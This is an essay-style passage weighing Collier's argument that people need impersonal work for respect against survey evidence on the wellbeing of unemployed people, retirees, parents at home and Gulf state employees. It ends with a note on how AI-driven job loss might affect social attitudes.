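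West Enders cared about their evenings. Relatives of about the same age and a few childhood friends met at one another's homes after work and stayed until late. The men sometimes gambled at a corner shop, but mostly everybody talked. According to Commentary's *The Old Neighborhood*, a review of the book, they talked about what friends had been doing, weddings and holidays, the good old days, and other people's behaviour. A West Ender earned respect by being good company and loyal to the group, and dreaded being without it.

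Staying in the group meant sharing its tastes. A man who preferred serious television dramas to boxing could expect ridicule, and the group disapproved of men who saved money instead of entertaining their friends properly. Boys who did too well at school were likely to be bullied. According to Commentary, Gans thought West Enders conformed more than people in the suburbs, which had a reputation for conformity. He liked his neighbours and campaigned against the demolition, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

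Commentary's reviewer thinks that some of Gans's psychological claims go well beyond his evidence, such as the claim that West Enders feared solitude because they had no clear image of themselves. That matters less for Collier, who mainly uses what Gans saw and heard. A bigger problem for her is that people who wanted an office job and a house in the suburbs had already moved away, and their old friends stopped visiting. The neighbourhood may have seemed so uniform partly because Gans met only those who had stayed.

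### Collier's case for impersonal work

Collier concludes from all three groups that people can live without a career but not without the respect of others. Groups police who belongs because any member's behaviour can embarrass everyone else. A waitress, by contrast, can be good at her job whoever her family is, and even customers who don't know her can see that.

Collier adds an argument from Adam Smith and other eighteenth-century Scottish thinkers. Before people could support themselves in a market, they needed allies and relatives to survive, so even their friendships were partly business. Once they could earn their own living, they could choose friends because they liked them. Collier fears that if people had to rely on relationships for their whole identity, they would become dependent on them again, even with all the money they needed.

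She supports this with three collections of interviews. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss talked to Americans who were relieved to return to work after the Covid lockdowns, mostly because they liked feeling competent and respected. In the 1930s, writers paid by the government recorded the life stories of thousands of elderly Americans, and a 2025 analysis found that work featured as prominently in them as family and community. In the 1970s, the broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed workers in Chicago, who complained less about boring tasks than about being treated like a "robot".

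The interviews are good evidence that many workers value respect, but they don't show that people would miss work if they could get respect another way. Strauss's interviewees compared work with lockdown, which is a poor test of life without a job. The elderly people of the 1930s had needed to work for most of their lives, and they told their stories during a depression, when many others couldn't find a job.

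Workplaces also shut people out. One of the workers Collier takes from Terkel's book, a Black man on the night shift at a car plant, was studying for a degree to get an office job he could already do. The West Enders had jobs, but those jobs brought them no respect, perhaps because employers gave them only work that anyone could do. So a job doesn't reliably provide the impersonal respect that Collier values. She could reply that impersonal rules at least give people a standard to appeal to, whereas a West Ender whose friends disapproved of him had nothing to appeal to.

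Collier also chose groups with strict boundaries as her cases. All three belonged to older hierarchies that could have produced the exclusion even without leisure. The French nobles had inherited their privileges, and the American women their social circles. The West Enders distrusted outsiders partly because their employers exploited them and their politicians were corrupt. Gans expected their habits to loosen as they became better off. Collier concedes much of this and says modern societies would start from a much saner position.

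The courtiers competed for money as well as respect, since royal favour brought them money, so they had the kind of dependence that Smith thought spoiled friendship. If everyone received the same secure income by right, flattering a neighbour wouldn't raise it, and people might be freer in their friendships than they are now. Ostrander's women are better evidence for Collier, because they already had plenty of money and still kept other people out. They still depended on their husbands, though, so Collier has no case of people with both free time and an income of their own. Retired people come closest, but she doesn't discuss them.

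### Surveys of people without jobs

Chan and colleagues searched academic databases, followed up references, and then searched again for groups they had neglected. Their review is not systematic, meaning they did not fix rules in advance for which studies count, and they say that the selection reflects their judgement. They gave priority to studies that follow the same people for years, and to events such as factory closures, in which people lose their jobs whether or not they were ill or unhappy beforehand. They left out trials of basic income. They also distinguish between mood during the day, satisfaction with life as a whole, and a sense of purpose, all of which people often call happiness.

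Unemployed people are worse off on most measures. They are less satisfied with their lives and have poorer mental health, and lost income explains only part of this. The harm grows the longer they are out of work. A Danish study of factory closures found that workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, even though Denmark has a generous welfare state. In a study of the 2008–09 recession, closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who had more public support.

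Unemployed people's mood over an average day is about the same as that of people with jobs. This is possible because most people don't enjoy working very much. If a worker rates eight hours at work at 4 out of 10 and eight hours of free time at 7, the average is 5.5. An unemployed person who enjoys free time less and rates all 16 hours at 5.5 has the same average, but may still be far less satisfied with life.

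The psychologist Marie Jahoda proposed that a job provides five things besides pay: a timetable, social contact, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. A study of unemployed Australians found that money worries were the strongest predictor of how they felt. Status, a timetable and common purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity didn't. Surveys in Europe found that people who lose their jobs don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, although they go out less when they can't afford it. This fits Collier's view that, after money, people mainly get respect from work, and it suggests that a busier social life wouldn't make up for losing that respect.

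Retired people don't work either, and over 90% of those in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed Americans through retirement found that about 70% felt much the same afterwards, 25% felt worse and then recovered, and 5% felt better. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so it left out some of the sickest.

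Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they had no real choice about retiring, because of poor health, the loss of a job or a relative who needed care. Chan and colleagues report that these retirees' wellbeing falls much as unemployed people's does. Early retirement also reduces memory and other mental abilities, which may affect even people who choose to retire. On average, retired people lose a little of their sense of purpose, although those who leave exhausting jobs over which they had little control often gain some.

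Volunteering seems to help older people, who benefit from as little as an hour a week and gain only slightly more beyond two hours. Healthy and cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, which probably explains part of the link, though one study assigned people to volunteer at random. Occasional care for grandchildren also helps, but grandparents who become the main carers are often under strain, grandfathers more than grandmothers.

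Parents who stay at home depend on a partner's income. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with mothers who would have preferred to be at home but worked because they needed the money. Depending on a partner is also risky in the long run. Women with their own income find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%.

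Gulf governments have given citizens jobs instead of leisure. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs were secure, well paid and fairly undemanding. Some young people preferred to stay unemployed until a public job came up rather than take a private one. Across Arab countries, public employees say they are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees do. Better pay and shorter days may explain the difference. Everyone in the comparison has a job, so it can't show whether citizens would be as happy with the same money and no job.

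The arrangement became less secure after oil prices collapsed in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private companies, but this was difficult because people expected the old wages. When people protested cuts to subsidies on necessities, governments often responded with repression.

### Who chose, and who paid

| Group | Main use of time | Did they choose it? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
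| French nobles | Ceremony, intrigue, gambling, talk | Few alternatives for someone of their rank | Their land and the king |
| Rich American wives, 1980s | Fundraising, hosting, family | Partly; a third disliked the volunteering | Their husbands and families |
| West Enders, 1950s | Manual jobs, then evenings of talk | The evenings, not the jobs | Their own wages |
| Unemployed people | Leisure and looking for work | No | Benefits, savings, relatives |
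| Retired people | Leisure, hobbies, volunteering, care | 70–80% did | Pensions and savings |
| Mothers at home | Childcare and housework | Some did | Their partners |
| Gulf citizens in state jobs | Undemanding paid work | Many did | The state, largely from oil |

Chan and colleagues attribute the differences in wellbeing to whether people chose to stop working, whether they found substitutes for what a job provides, and what the people around them thought of their not working. Collier's cases mostly fit this explanation, although nobody measured courtiers' wellbeing.

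The evidence is clearest on choice. People who stay at home with children or give up a job at 62 tend to be content if they wanted to and unhappy if they didn't. The women Ostrander interviewed had no legal or financial need to sit on charity boards, so a questionnaire would probably have recorded their volunteering as a free choice. But one of them said, "If you're brought up this way, you just do it." A society without necessary work could have many social obligations like this.

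Both interviews and surveys also show that people who pay have power over those they support. D'Alembert had to be good company, Ostrander's women deferred to their husbands, and Gulf citizens had little say when the state changed its policy. Retired people are better protected, perhaps because a pension is a right they don't have to keep earning through good behaviour.

The review recommends volunteering as a substitute for work and a source of structure and purpose, whereas Ostrander's women doubted that their volunteering achieved anything. The review also reports that volunteers benefit more if they feel appreciated and have a variety of things to do, which may explain the difference. The Wilson Quarterly's *Labors of Love* quotes a study of American volunteers, which found that people often admire them but devalue what they do because they assume a job worth doing would be paid. That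 assumption might weaken if machines did most paid work.

These surveys can't test Collier's main objection to relational societies. She agrees that Ostrander's women and Gans's West Enders mostly enjoyed their lives, but she dislikes how narrow those lives were and how the groups treated people who didn't fit in. A group that excluded everyone else would still score high on a survey of its members' life satisfaction.

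The third factor, social norms, bears directly on her claims about respect. According to an analysis that combined 29 studies, unemployment hurts people more in countries where the expectation to work is stronger. In a German study, unemployed people became clearly more satisfied with their lives when they reached pension age, although their income and daily routine changed little. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the age at which they could retire early. Some of this improvement could be relief at no longer having to look for work, but much of it probably comes from a change in status, since people who had felt like failures were now pensioners.

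Pensioners get this respect without having to do anything, but that may be because others assume they have already done their share. Neighbours who respect a pensioner might think less of someone who had lived on a dividend since the age of 18, even if both received the same amount from the same fund.

Attitudes could also change if enough people stopped working. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less if their partner, the other adults in their household or many people of their own sex in the region are also out of work, even though this makes it harder to find a job. The comfort may only be psychological, since job loss raised death rates more in places with high unemployment. The comfort would also take a long time to reach everyone. If AI replaced a tenth of workers, the rest would go on judging people by their jobs, and those who had lost theirs would be in much the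 same position as unemployed people today.
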